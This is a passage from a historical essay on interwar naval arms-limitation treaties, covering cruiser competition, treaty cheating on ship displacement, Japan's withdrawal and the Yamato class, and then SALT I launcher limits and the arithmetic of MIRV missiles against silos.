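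Speed rose by about 22 percent in the fifteen years between the two designs, or a little over 1 percent a year. Battleships were therefore improving slowly enough for a conference every eight or ten years to keep up with them. Engine power grew much faster, at nearly 7 percent a year, but a ship needs far more power for each additional knot.

The difference in fully loaded weight shows how the definition of a ton affected design. *North Carolina* could carry more than 6,000 tons of oil and *Nelson* about 4,000, and none of that fuel counted toward the treaty limit. The United States had asked for that exemption and used it to build ships that could fight far from any base.

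### The fortification clause

Article XIX had made the need for range more urgent. In it the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific territories, and not to improve repair facilities or coast defences there. For the United States this covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutian Islands, but not Hawaii. For Britain it included Hong Kong but not Australia, New Zealand or Singapore, which lies west of the treaty's line. Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa and several island chains.

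American planners preparing for war with Japan now had to get a fleet nearly 5,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to the Philippines, with no secure dockyard at the far end. This problem fell largely to the General Board, senior officers who advised the navy secretary on which ships to build and what they should be able to do. The board pressed for endurance in almost every type of ship, and the navy developed long-range submarines, supply ships and floating dry docks that could travel with the fleet. The navy also favoured aircraft carriers because a carrier brings an airfield with it.

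John Kuehn, a military historian and former naval aviator, discusses the board in the Acquisition Talk interview *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019), along with how constraints may spur innovation. The host singles out the board's habit of withholding judgment until after experiments. This habit suited carriers, which the treaty encouraged navies to try. The parties classed all carriers existing or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age instead of waiting twenty years. Navies had used nearly all of their capital-ship tonnage and almost none of their carrier tonnage, and Somogyi and Blanton think this did much to encourage carrier building. The United States completed two battlecruisers from its scrapping list as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

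The Americans could not make good carriers of these hulls within 33,000 tons. They decided that the 3,000-ton allowance for rebuilding old ships applied to these conversions too, so the two ships actually displaced about 36,000 tons each. Even at the official figure, they used up 66,000 of the 135,000 tons available. The navy then had to decide how to divide the remaining 69,000. It built *Ranger*, of about 14,500 tons, found her too small, and moved up to about 20,000 tons each for *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. *Wasp* had to fit into what was left, so she was smaller and less well protected than those two.

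The treaty alone does not explain this. Britain had the same carrier allowance and a head start in 1922, yet its naval aviation fell behind, partly because the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the period. American bases in the western Pacific might also have stayed weak without Article XIX. In 1939, more than two years after the clause expired, the House of Representatives refused to pay for harbour work at Guam. *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (Andrade, 1966) concludes that the treaty limits were easier to live with than the neglect of Congress. The clause probably mattered most because it ruled out stronger bases, which officers would otherwise have kept requesting, and left them to work on alternatives.

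## Competition in cruisers and other classes the caps left open, 1922–1938

Under the Washington treaty a cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a navy could build as many as it liked. Cruisers were fast, lightly armoured warships that scouted for the battle fleet, protected merchant ships or hunted the enemy's. Hughes had also wanted to cap their total tonnage. According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), he failed because France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. In December 1921 Hughes proposed the limit on each ship instead.

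### The treaty cruiser

The ceiling was well above what most navies had been building. Cruisers normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns. The British *Hawkins* class came closest to the new limit, at 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns. American officers in London during the war had admired its design, and by 1920 the General Board was considering a plan for ten cruisers of 10,000 tons. Hughes took the ceiling from the board's advice, so the Americans had in effect proposed the ship they already wanted.

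Each navy had its own reasons to build up to the limit. The Americans needed range in the Pacific, where they had few bases. According to *London Naval Treaty* (Ramold, 2022), the Japanese wanted heavily armed cruisers to make up for their smaller allowance of battleships. The British would have preferred many small ships to patrol their trade routes. But a cruiser with 6-inch guns might be unable to beat or escape one with 8-inch guns, so once one navy built to the limit, the others had good reason to follow.

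*On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) counts the 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns in 1927. By the end of the decade, Britain and Japan had also begun a few smaller cruisers with the same guns.

| Navy | 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruisers in 1927 | All 8-inch cruisers laid down by the end of 1929 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Empire | 13 building | 15 |
| Japan | 8 building or projected | 12 |
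| United States | 2 laid down, of 8 authorized | 8 |

France and Italy had seven heavy cruisers each by 1934. The Americans started slowly because Congress thought the Washington treaty had made large naval budgets unnecessary. Congress authorized eight cruisers in 1924 but did not fund them at first.

The 10,000-ton ceiling also produced unbalanced ships. Designers could not fit 8-inch guns, high speed, long range and good armour within it, and they mostly gave up the armour. American builders called the results "tin clads", according to *Treaty Cruiser*. The 8-inch gun was not clearly better than the 6-inch. Its 250-pound shell needed loading machinery, while a sailor could load a 100-pound 6-inch shell by hand. The General Board's studies found that the smaller gun would score more hits and the larger one would fire a greater weight of shell. Fanning suspects that the board chose the 8-inch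 gun because it was larger. By 1926 a senior Admiralty officer thought the new British cruisers had too much gun and too little protection, and suggested a smaller calibre.

### The Geneva conference of 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other Washington powers to a conference in Geneva in the summer of 1927 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not take part. The United States proposed extending the 5:5:3 ratio to these ships, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for itself and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Within its total, each navy could build any cruisers the Washington treaty allowed.

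Britain wanted about seventy cruisers. A total of 300,000 tons would allow thirty ships of 10,000 tons each, or seventy averaging about 4,300 tons. The British therefore proposed a strict limit on the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns and a second type with guns of at most 6 inches, which Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) lists at 7,500 tons. In the delegates' joint statement, printed in the U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 1 to September 1* (1927), the British opposed a cap on total tonnage alone because "the largest ship and the heaviest gun permissible must inevitably become the standard".

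The cruisers of the previous five years bore them out. But the American objections were also sound. Small cruisers lacked the range to cross the Pacific, which mattered less to Britain because it had bases around the world. Britain also had five times as many large merchant ships as the United States that it could convert into cruisers. These liners could carry 6-inch guns, so they would be more useful in a war if there were fewer 8-inch cruisers.

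Japan wanted low totals. It offered to build no 8-inch cruisers before 1936 beyond those already authorized if it was allowed 315,000 tons of surface ships other than battleships and carriers. Time reported that Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, told reporters he could be happy with either Britain or Japan if the other were away. The Americans gave ground on tonnage, and Time reported that they had agreed with the British on 450,000 tons of cruisers as a basis. But they would not accept a tight limit on 8-inch guns, and the conference ended on 4 August without a treaty.

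Mistrust had made agreement harder. The British disclosed that they had measured their battleships by an older method and that the fleet came to about 604,000 tons by the treaty's definition, which made the battleship ratio nearer 6:5:3 than 5:5:3. Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate and member of the General Board, felt that the British had misled him about accepting equality. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, governments concluded that technical specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise at the next conference.

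### The yardstick

Congress responded to the failure at Geneva by expanding the cruiser programme. By February 1929 the United States had twenty-three 8-inch cruisers built, under construction or authorized, which gave the British a reason to compromise. Jones suggested a formula for comparing a small cruiser with a large one, and in April Gibson proposed a similar "yardstick" at Geneva. It would count a ship's tonnage for less if the ship was old or carried smaller guns.

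This was an attempt to cap N × q instead of N, so it required agreement on q. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one, since it fired faster and did as much damage at normal ranges. He thought a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value after twenty years, while the General Board said 50 percent. A twenty-year-old, 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would therefore count as 4,320 tons on Jones's figures, or 3,600 with the board's figure for age. For thirty such ships, the difference comes to 21,600 tons, enough for two new heavy cruisers.

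The Americans never told the British which values they were using in the yardstick. The board called the age and gun factors subjective and preferred plain tonnage by category, and Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state, later recalled Jones dismissing the yardstick as camouflage. Even so, it led the two governments to resume negotiating, and by September 1929 Britain had lowered its demand from seventy cruisers to fifty.

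### The London treaty of 1930

The treaty signed at London in April 1930 extended the battleship holiday to 1936 and capped the classes that Washington had left open. The text, reproduced by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divides cruisers into two groups at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches. It defines a cruiser as any surface warship above 1,850 tons, or with a gun above 5.1 inches, that does not belong to a larger class or an exempt one.

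| Limit for the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches), number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Japan's allowance across these classes came to just under 70 percent of America's, the share it had failed to get for battleships at Washington. The parties also set qualitative limits. No new submarine could exceed 2,000 tons, though each party could have three larger ones, and ships over 1,500 tons could make up no more than 16 percent of a navy's destroyer tonnage.

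The heavy-cruiser caps stopped governments from building some of the ships they had planned. The First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that Britain would cancel three heavy cruisers, Japan would stay at its existing twelve, and the United States would complete fifteen by 1936 instead of twenty-three (Hansard, 1930). The United States could finish three more in the following years, or exchange each of them for 15,166 tons of light cruisers.

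The figure of 15,166 tons seems to come from the cruiser totals, not from a judgment that a ton of heavy cruiser was worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser. Fifteen heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons, 143,500 tons of light cruisers and three times 15,166 tons add up to 338,998 tons, and Britain's cruiser total was 339,000. The negotiators apparently picked the rate that would make the two countries equal in tons. On Jones's valuation of the guns, the rate would have been closer to one for one.

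France and Italy did not accept these caps, so the treaty gave the three powers that did an *escalator clause*. A party could exceed its limits if new construction by an outside state materially affected its security. It could decide this alone, but had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then increase the same class in proportion. Without the clause, Britain would have been bound while France and Italy built freely, and it would probably not have signed. But the clause also made the caps depend on the restraint of countries outside them.

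Navies also used the exemption for surface warships of up to 600 tons. Japan designed torpedo boats of about 535 tons with much of a destroyer's armament. One of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934 because she carried too much weight too high.

### The *Mogami* and *Brooklyn* classes

The treaty limited light cruisers to 6.1-inch guns but did not limit how many they could carry, and a light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons. Japan had 50,955 tons available for new light cruisers. According to Navypedia, the naval staff divided nearly all of it among four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. The first four became the *Mogami* class. Each had fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, on a hull developed from a heavy cruiser that Japan could no longer build.

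The designers had tried to fit too much into the ships. The first ones were unstable, and their welded hulls cracked when the guns were fired. After repairs they displaced about 11,200 tons.

In 1939 and 1940, after Japan had left the treaties, its navy replaced the fifteen guns on each ship with ten 8-inch guns. The designers had allowed for the change from the start. According to NavWeaps, some of the old turrets went to the battleship *Yamato*, and the two *Tone*-class cruisers, planned at 8,450 tons, received 8-inch guns while still under construction. Japan thus gained six heavy cruisers from its light-cruiser allowance. Its preparations, which broke no rule on gun calibre, are an early example of planning for *breakout*, a rapid move past a treaty's limits.

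The larger guns were less of an improvement than their size suggests. In trials in 1938, *Mogami*'s sister *Mikuma* placed her 6.1-inch salvos more tightly than the older 8-inch cruisers did. Fifteen 6.1-inch guns firing 123-pound shells five times a minute deliver about 9,200 pounds a minute, compared with about 8,300 for ten 8-inch guns firing 277-pound shells three times a minute. Japan presumably wanted the heavier shell because it pierced thicker armour.

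The United States replied with the *Brooklyn* class, nine ships of nearly 10,000 tons, each also carrying fifteen guns, of 6-inch caliber. The treaty classed them as light cruisers, but they could fire a greater weight of shells per minute than an American heavy cruiser. A new loading system let each gun fire eight or more 130-pound shells a minute, so the fifteen guns together could fire at least 15,600 pounds a minute. A heavy cruiser's nine 8-inch guns, each firing four 260-pound shells a minute, could fire about 9,400 pounds.

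The move to large 6-inch cruisers hurt Britain most, since it had wanted that category in order to have many small ships. It answered Japan's *Mogami* with the *Southampton* class, of about 9,100 tons and twelve guns. The London treaty let Britain complete 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, enough for seventeen ships of 5,200 tons but only ten the size of *Southampton*. The British had argued correctly at Geneva that the largest permitted ship becomes the standard, and this happened again with 6-inch cruisers.

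### Germany's *Deutschland* class

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but the Treaty of Versailles limited it to six armoured ships and capped replacements at 10,000 tons each. The Allies expected slow vessels for coast defence, but the treaty did not limit their gun calibre, and in 1929 Germany laid down *Deutschland* with six 11-inch guns. Welding and diesel engines saved weight, and the diesels gave her enough range to raid shipping across the Atlantic. She and her two sisters all exceeded 10,000 tons.

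*Deutschland* could outgun any treaty cruiser and, at about 28 knots, outrun nearly every battleship. Only a few British and Japanese battlecruisers could both outgun and outrun her. The Washington powers had left a wide gap between their 10,000-ton cruisers and their 35,000-ton battleships, and none could fill it without giving up battleship tonnage, because any ship with guns above 8 inches counted as a capital ship.

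France responded to Germany's *Deutschland* by laying down *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons, in 1932. Italy began two *Littorio*-class battleships in 1934, and France began *Richelieu* in 1935. Britain agreed that same year that Germany could build up to 35 percent of British naval strength, within the qualitative limits of the Washington and London treaties. *Deutschland*, built to the limit Versailles had set for Germany, had helped to restart battleship building in Europe, although France and Italy had both kept the right to build since 1922.

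### Aircraft on capped carriers

The Washington treaty's definition covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, and in 1929 Japan began building a smaller one, *Ryujo*. The London treaty closed this gap in 1930 by counting carriers of every size. The treaties set no limit on the number of planes a carrier could have, or on what those planes could do.

A navy normally had to keep a carrier for twenty years, but it could replace the aircraft on board at any time. The US Navy's torpedo bomber of 1928, the Martin T4M, had a top speed of about 114 miles an hour. Its replacement in 1937, the Douglas TBD, reached about 206. Torpedo bomber speed therefore rose by nearly 7 percent a year, compared with a little over 1 percent a year for battleship speed between *Nelson* and *North Carolina*.

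Crews also improved carriers. The Americans parked aircraft on the flight deck instead of fitting them all in the hangar. *Yorktown*, of about 20,000 tons, could operate around eighty aircraft, while Britain's *Illustrious*, of 23,000 tons, was designed for thirty-six. The difference came partly from the heavy armour around the British hangar and partly from how each navy handled its aircraft.

It's hard to say how much of this was substitution. Air forces and airlines were paying for better engines and airframes anyway, so naval aircraft would have become faster without any treaty. The treaties had more effect on the number of ships that could carry aircraft, because they capped it.

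### The London treaty of 1936

When the powers met again in London in December 1935, Japan demanded equality and left the conference when the others refused. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that dropped the limits on total tonnage and kept only qualitative limits on the types of ship a navy could build. These limits were the same for every navy and required none to accept an inferior ratio, so the signatories could still hope that Japan and Italy would accept them.

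NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the terms of the 1936 London treaty. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, carriers 23,000 tons or submarines 2,000 tons. Until 1943 the parties would build no more heavy cruisers, no light cruisers above 8,000 tons and no capital ships below 17,500 tons. This barred new cruisers and capital ships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, the range that had included the treaty cruiser and *Deutschland*. Within these limits, Britain and the United States could build as many ships as they could afford.

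The treaty's main novelty was advance notice. Each party had to announce its building programme every year and, at least four months before laying a keel, give the others the ship's displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed, guns, torpedo tubes and approximate number of aircraft. If it made an important change to the design, it had to wait another four months. A rival would learn of a new type of ship years before it was ready to fight. The list did not include armour, and nobody could inspect a shipyard to check the figures.

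### From 14-inch guns to 45,000 tons

Britain had also persuaded the others to reduce the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14. According to Naval Gazing, the British did not believe anyone could design a balanced 35,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns and the speed navies now wanted. The lower limit would apply only if all five Washington powers accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit went back to 16 inches.

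Britain had proposed the lower limit on gun size, and it ended up worst off. It needed new battleships quickly and laid down the first two ships of the *King George V* class on 1 January 1937, with 14-inch guns. Changing the guns would have caused a long delay. The United States was in less of a hurry and could still give *North Carolina* the larger guns.

The new treaty also had an escalator clause. If a state outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship above the limits, a party could depart from them after giving notice and consulting the others for three months. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan declined to give any information. It had laid down *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, three months earlier.

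The parties could not prove this, but they took the refusal as sufficient reason to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons in June 1938. They left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being, and France said it would stay at 35,000 as long as no other power on the European continent went higher. The United States used the full allowance for the *Iowa* class, which carried nine 16-inch guns, like *North Carolina*. The navy used most of the extra weight to make the ships faster. With 212,000 horsepower, they could reach 33 knots, five more than *North Carolina*.

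## Cheating, withdrawal and what the naval treaties achieved

Under the naval treaties, each government weighed its own ships and reported the weights to the others, and several understated them. The German figures below come from a naval document of February 1938, which prosecutors at Nuremberg used as evidence against Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the navy's former commander. Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* reproduces his testimony about it, given under questioning by his own lawyer. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives the weight of one of Italy's *Zara*-class ships. The other weights are approximate, and published sources differ on them.

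| Ship | Country | Declared standard displacement (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Myoko*, heavy cruiser, 1929 | Japan | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
| *Gorizia* (*Zara* class), heavy cruiser, 1931 | Italy | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
| *Mogami*, light cruiser, 1935 | Japan | 8,500 | 11,200 after repairs | 32% |
| *Scharnhorst*, battleship, 1939 | Germany | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
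| *Littorio*, battleship, 1940 | Italy | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |
| *Bismarck*, battleship, 1940 | Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| *Lexington*, aircraft carrier, 1927 | United States | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| *King George V*, battleship, 1940 | Britain | 35,000 | 36,700 | 5% |

Navy General Board, a naval history website, says that only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to meet the limits. The table roughly supports this. The American excess depended on a generous reading of one clause, and the British ship entered service in wartime, after the limits had lapsed.

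Raeder did not dispute the violation. He testified that the navy expected to have very few battleships and had added bulkheads to make them harder to sink, and that its designers lacked experience, having built no heavy warships for years. He had reason to play the violation down, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, says he told his architects from the start to design a ship well over the limit.

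Germany broke the qualitative limit, but his claim that it kept within its total tonnage holds up better. Germany's agreement with Britain allowed it 35 percent of Britain's 525,000 tons of capital ships, or 183,750 tons. The four new battleships actually weighed 146,000 tons in total, and the three ships of the *Deutschland* class brought the total to about 180,000. The four battleships were 24,000 tons over their declared weights, less than the weight of one treaty battleship and under 5 percent of the British allowance.

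### What rival navies knew

The German document also records that the navy had understated *Bismarck*'s draught by 80 centimetres. On a hull of her length and beam, that difference accounts for roughly 4,900 of the missing 6,700 tons. Draught was the obvious dimension to falsify because it changes with the fuel and ammunition on board.

None of the naval treaties provided for inspection. Governments kept warship designs secret, and an inspector checking a ship's weight would probably have learned much about its armour too. The treaties limited standard displacement, which excluded fuel and reserve water, so an inspector would also have had to measure actual weight and subtract both. *Gorizia* weighed 11,700 tons by the treaty's definition and 14,300 fully loaded. An inspector who misjudged what was in its tanks could easily have missed that it was 1,700 tons over the treaty limit.

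In 1936, a few months before the Washington treaty expired, an explosion on board forced *Gorizia* into dock at Gibraltar, where British officers examined her and found her well over the limit. The British suspected *Mogami* from her published figures alone, because no British designer could see how to fit fifteen guns and such high speed into 8,500 tons. A British naval constructor reportedly said that the Japanese were either building their ships out of cardboard or lying.

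The Admiralty did worse with *Bismarck*. In July 1936 Germany gave Britain supposed dimensions for the ship that indicated a broad hull and a shallow draught. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Admiralty concluded that Germany meant to use the ship in the Baltic and not against British trade in the Atlantic. Some naval intelligence officers had doubts by early 1937, but Britain could have proved a breach only by measuring the ship. Its remedies, the escalator clause and withdrawal, both meant building bigger British ships.

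### Japan's notice of withdrawal

Japan withdrew openly. On 29 December 1934 its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, gave notice that it would end the 1922 treaty. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratios and to ban or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but all had declined. Saito added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy aggressively. In a speech a month earlier, preserved in Papers Past's *No Ratios*, he had proposed one upper limit for every navy.

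Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, answered that nations had a right to equal security, which was different from equal armaments. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) argued that defensive needs varied. The United States and Britain had to divide their fleets between oceans, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. Equal totals would have made Japan by far the strongest power there.

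The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits bound Japan until the end of 1936, when the London treaty of 1930 also expired. The delay gave the other powers time to negotiate the 1936 treaty and its escalator clause. It also gave Japan time to design a ship it could not yet legally build. In October 1934, two months before Saito delivered the notice, the naval staff had asked for studies of a battleship with 18-inch guns.

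### The *Yamato* class

Japan laid down *Yamato* at Kure on 4 November 1937, ten months after the limits expired. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, 83 percent over the old ceiling, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Japan had begun three sister ships by the end of 1940.

The purpose was to offset American numbers with better ships. NavWeaps quotes secret testimony in which the navy minister told the Japanese parliament that freedom to choose the type of ship would bring an advantage "which obviates the necessity for numerical equality". In terms of the model K = N × q, he meant to raise q enough to make up for a smaller N. The planners also counted on the Panama Canal's 110-foot-wide locks, which they calculated would be too narrow for an American ship able to match *Yamato*.

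Foreign observers correctly suspected that Japan was moving toward bigger ships and guns. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported that naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build ships of up to 50,000 tons, and that the British believed it was testing 18-inch guns. He also relayed the navy minister's explanation that Japan kept its building plans secret because publishing them would drag it into naval competition. In January 1938 the American attaché reported two battleships under construction at well over 35,000 tons. The British, French and German attachés put them at 45,000 tons, the new ceiling that Britain, France and the United States chose that June.

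The estimates then got worse. In October 1942 the US Office of Naval Intelligence credited the class with 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Japan contributed to the error by calling the gun a "special type 40 cm", which is about 16 inches. In February 1944 an aircraft photographed one of the ships at Truk, a Japanese base in the central Pacific. Analysts correctly identified the guns as 18-inch, and ship designers put her at 60,000 tons or more, then argued that such a ship would be impractical. The office's weekly bulletin still listed her at 40,000 tons that August. NavWeaps shows American staff officers using the correct gun size before *Yamato*'s last voyage in April 1945, when carrier aircraft sank her, so Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020) overstates the failure in saying that the navy learned the true figures only after the war.

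### Did the treaties work?

Admiral Hilary Jones said in evidence printed by the US Senate that naval limitation had two aims, to make war less likely and to lower taxes.

The treaties did much better at saving taxpayers money. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year to about $330 million in 1923, and stayed below $380 million a year through 1934. Japan's naval spending had halved by the middle of the 1920s. Some of this would have happened anyway, because governments were still winding down from the war and, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer 2023), British output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921 alone. Shipbuilding is stronger evidence of the treaties' effect. Britain, the United States and Japan together laid down two capital ships from 1922 to 1936, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and nineteen from 1937 to 1940.

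Naval Gazing concludes that the Washington treaty stopped an arms race, cut spending and was good for everyone, including Japan, with its much smaller economy. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that in an open race Japan would have run out of money first and then had to fight or give up its place as a naval power. Both assume that the United States would have spent its wealth on warships. Congress might not have agreed to that, in which case Japan gave up more at Washington than the size of its economy suggests. Naval Gazing also says that the pause in building did terrible damage to the private British firms that built battleships, and that Admiral David Beatty, a British delegate, had asked for slow, continuous building instead.

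R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a 2026 think-tank commentary that warns the United States against binding agreements on AI, judges the treaty much more harshly. It argues that the treaty "merely reorganized the competition in a way that favored the party willing to defect". On this account, Japan began unrestricted construction after withdrawing in 1934, and the other navies were left organized around limits that Japan no longer recognized.

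This is partly true. Japan had designed *Mogami* to take bigger guns later, and Britain was left with 14-inch guns on its new battleships. In December 1941 Japan had ten aircraft carriers, while the United States had seven, only three of them in the Pacific. But Japan was bound until the end of 1936 like the other signatories, and much of the American weakness came from building less than the treaties allowed. The London treaty of 1930 allowed the United States about 114,000 tons more cruisers than Japan. Congress did not authorize building up to treaty strength until 1934, and in March 1938 the American cruiser fleet was still short of its limit, according to a newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. If the United States had built its full allowance, it would have been in a much better position when Japan withdrew.

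The advantage was also short-lived. In July 1940 Congress authorized another 1,325,000 tons of warships, two and a half times the American battleship allowance of 1922. Maurer and Maurer call Japan's build-up self-defeating for this reason. They argue that politics made the limits possible and then destroyed them. In 1921 voters and finance ministers wanted to spend less, and the British and Japanese governments feared what the United States would build if they refused limits. Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who led Japan's delegation, said that his country could not compete with the Americans. By the 1930s the Depression had turned Americans inward, and Japanese naval leaders decided that American wealth mattered little if Washington would not spend it on warships.

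This explanation fits the timing best. Japan accepted a battleship ratio in 1922 and rejected the same ratio in 1934, so the terms alone cannot account for the change. Japanese politics had shifted in between. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes how Katō Hiroharu, chief of the naval staff and no ally of the earlier Katō, tried to get the emperor to block the 1930 treaty. The navy then claimed that the government had infringed the emperor's right of command by signing it. A nationalist shot the prime minister in November 1930.

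But the terms helped to produce the politics, because a ratio that openly ranked Japan below two other powers gave officers a grievance to campaign on. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions during the Washington conference and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent. One of them, Herbert Yardley, published the story in 1931, which made the bargain look even worse to the Japanese public.

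The limits probably made war less likely while they lasted, which was Jones's other aim, and their collapse made it more likely. Maurer and Maurer think Japan attacked in 1941 because its head start in building was about to disappear, which is the danger Huntington saw in a race of numbers.

### Numbers held better than size

| Limit | How long it held | Largest breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of capital ships | 1922–1936 for Britain, the United States and Japan | None |
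| Number of heavy cruisers | 1930–1936 for the same three | None, though Japan prepared six light cruisers for conversion |
| 35,000 tons per battleship | Italy broke it in ships begun in 1934, Germany in 1936 | 19 percent before Japan was free of it, 83 percent after |
| 10,000 tons per cruiser | Japan broke it in the 1920s | 17 percent among heavy cruisers |
| 16-inch guns | 1922–1937 | 18.1 inches |

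Governments kept to the limits on numbers because nobody could hide a battleship for the roughly three years it took to build. They did cheat on the limits on size, but most of the false figures understated a ship's size by 20 percent or less, within the 30 percent or so that a navy could conceal by Naval Gazing's estimate. The limits still made a difference. In 1921 Britain and Japan both had designs for battleships with 18-inch guns, but neither country began building one until Japan was free of the treaties.

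The treaties did not stop ships from getting better, and governments brought some ships they had given up back into service. The 1930 treaty required Japan to disarm the old battlecruiser *Hiei* and keep her only for training. Japan removed some of her guns, her side armour and most of her boilers. It began rebuilding her in November 1936, and by 1940 she could make about 30 knots, faster than when she was new. In December 1941 she escorted the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

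## Counting launchers in SALT I and the growth in warheads

The naval treaties worked best when they counted whole ships, which no government could hide. American and Soviet negotiators in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969, also chose to count something hard to hide, missile launchers. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an agreement that froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

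SALT I did not limit the number of warheads a missile could carry. The United States had already begun to fit its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several different targets. Between 1970 and 1978, without adding a launcher, it more than quadrupled the number of targets its missiles could hit.

### How a MIRV missile works

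A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and coasts the rest of the way, so its speed and direction when the engines stop determine where it lands. To hit several targets, a missile has to change speed or direction slightly before it releases each warhead.

1. The booster, which has three rocket stages in the American Minuteman III, burns for about three minutes. It leaves its payload above most of the atmosphere, travelling at roughly seven kilometres a second.
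2. The payload is a small manoeuvring vehicle called the *bus*. It carries the warheads, a guidance system and its own small rocket engines.
3. The guidance system works out the speed and direction needed to reach the first target, and the engines correct any difference. The bus turns to the right angle, releases one warhead and backs away gently so as not to disturb it.
4. The engines adjust the speed and direction of the bus to suit the second target, and it releases another warhead. It repeats this until it is empty.
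5. Each warhead, inside a heat-resistant cone, coasts for another twenty minutes or so and falls on its target without power.

Small changes in velocity are enough to send warheads to separate targets. On a flight of 10,000 kilometres, an extra metre per second forward carries a warhead about six kilometres farther, while a metre per second sideways moves it only about one kilometre. Hitting two targets 60 kilometres apart therefore takes a change of about 10 metres per second if one lies beyond the other, and about 60 if they lie side by side, so the area that one missile can cover is long and narrow. The bus and its fuel use some of the weight a missile can carry, so a MIRV missile carries less explosive power than a single-warhead missile of the same size.

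Some older missiles, including the American Polaris A-3 and one version of the Soviet SS-9, released three warheads without a bus to steer them separately. The warheads landed in a cluster around one target, which made them harder to intercept but did not let the missile attack more targets.

### Silos destroyed per missile

MIRVs changed what each side could expect from firing first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If the attacker fires all 1,000 missiles, it destroys 500 and has none left, while the other country still has 500.

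With ten warheads on each missile and two aimed at each silo, one missile can threaten five silos. The attacker can cover all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800.

In practice, some warheads fail or miss. Let p be the probability that one warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at, m the number of warheads on each missile and n the number aimed at each silo. If the warheads fail independently, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, and the average number of silos destroyed per missile is

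D = (m / n) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

With p = 0.8, one warhead destroys a silo 80 percent of the time, and two destroy it 96 percent of the time.

| Warheads per missile | Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos destroyed per missile | Missiles needed to attack 1,000 silos | Silos that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.44 | 667 | 40 |
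| 10 | 1 | 8 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.8 | 200 | 40 |

With one warhead per missile, D can never exceed p, so an attacker uses up at least as many missiles as it destroys, however accurate its missiles are. With ten warheads per missile, it destroys more than it uses even if p is as low as 0.2. When both sides have such missiles, each can gain by firing first, and each knows that the other can too.

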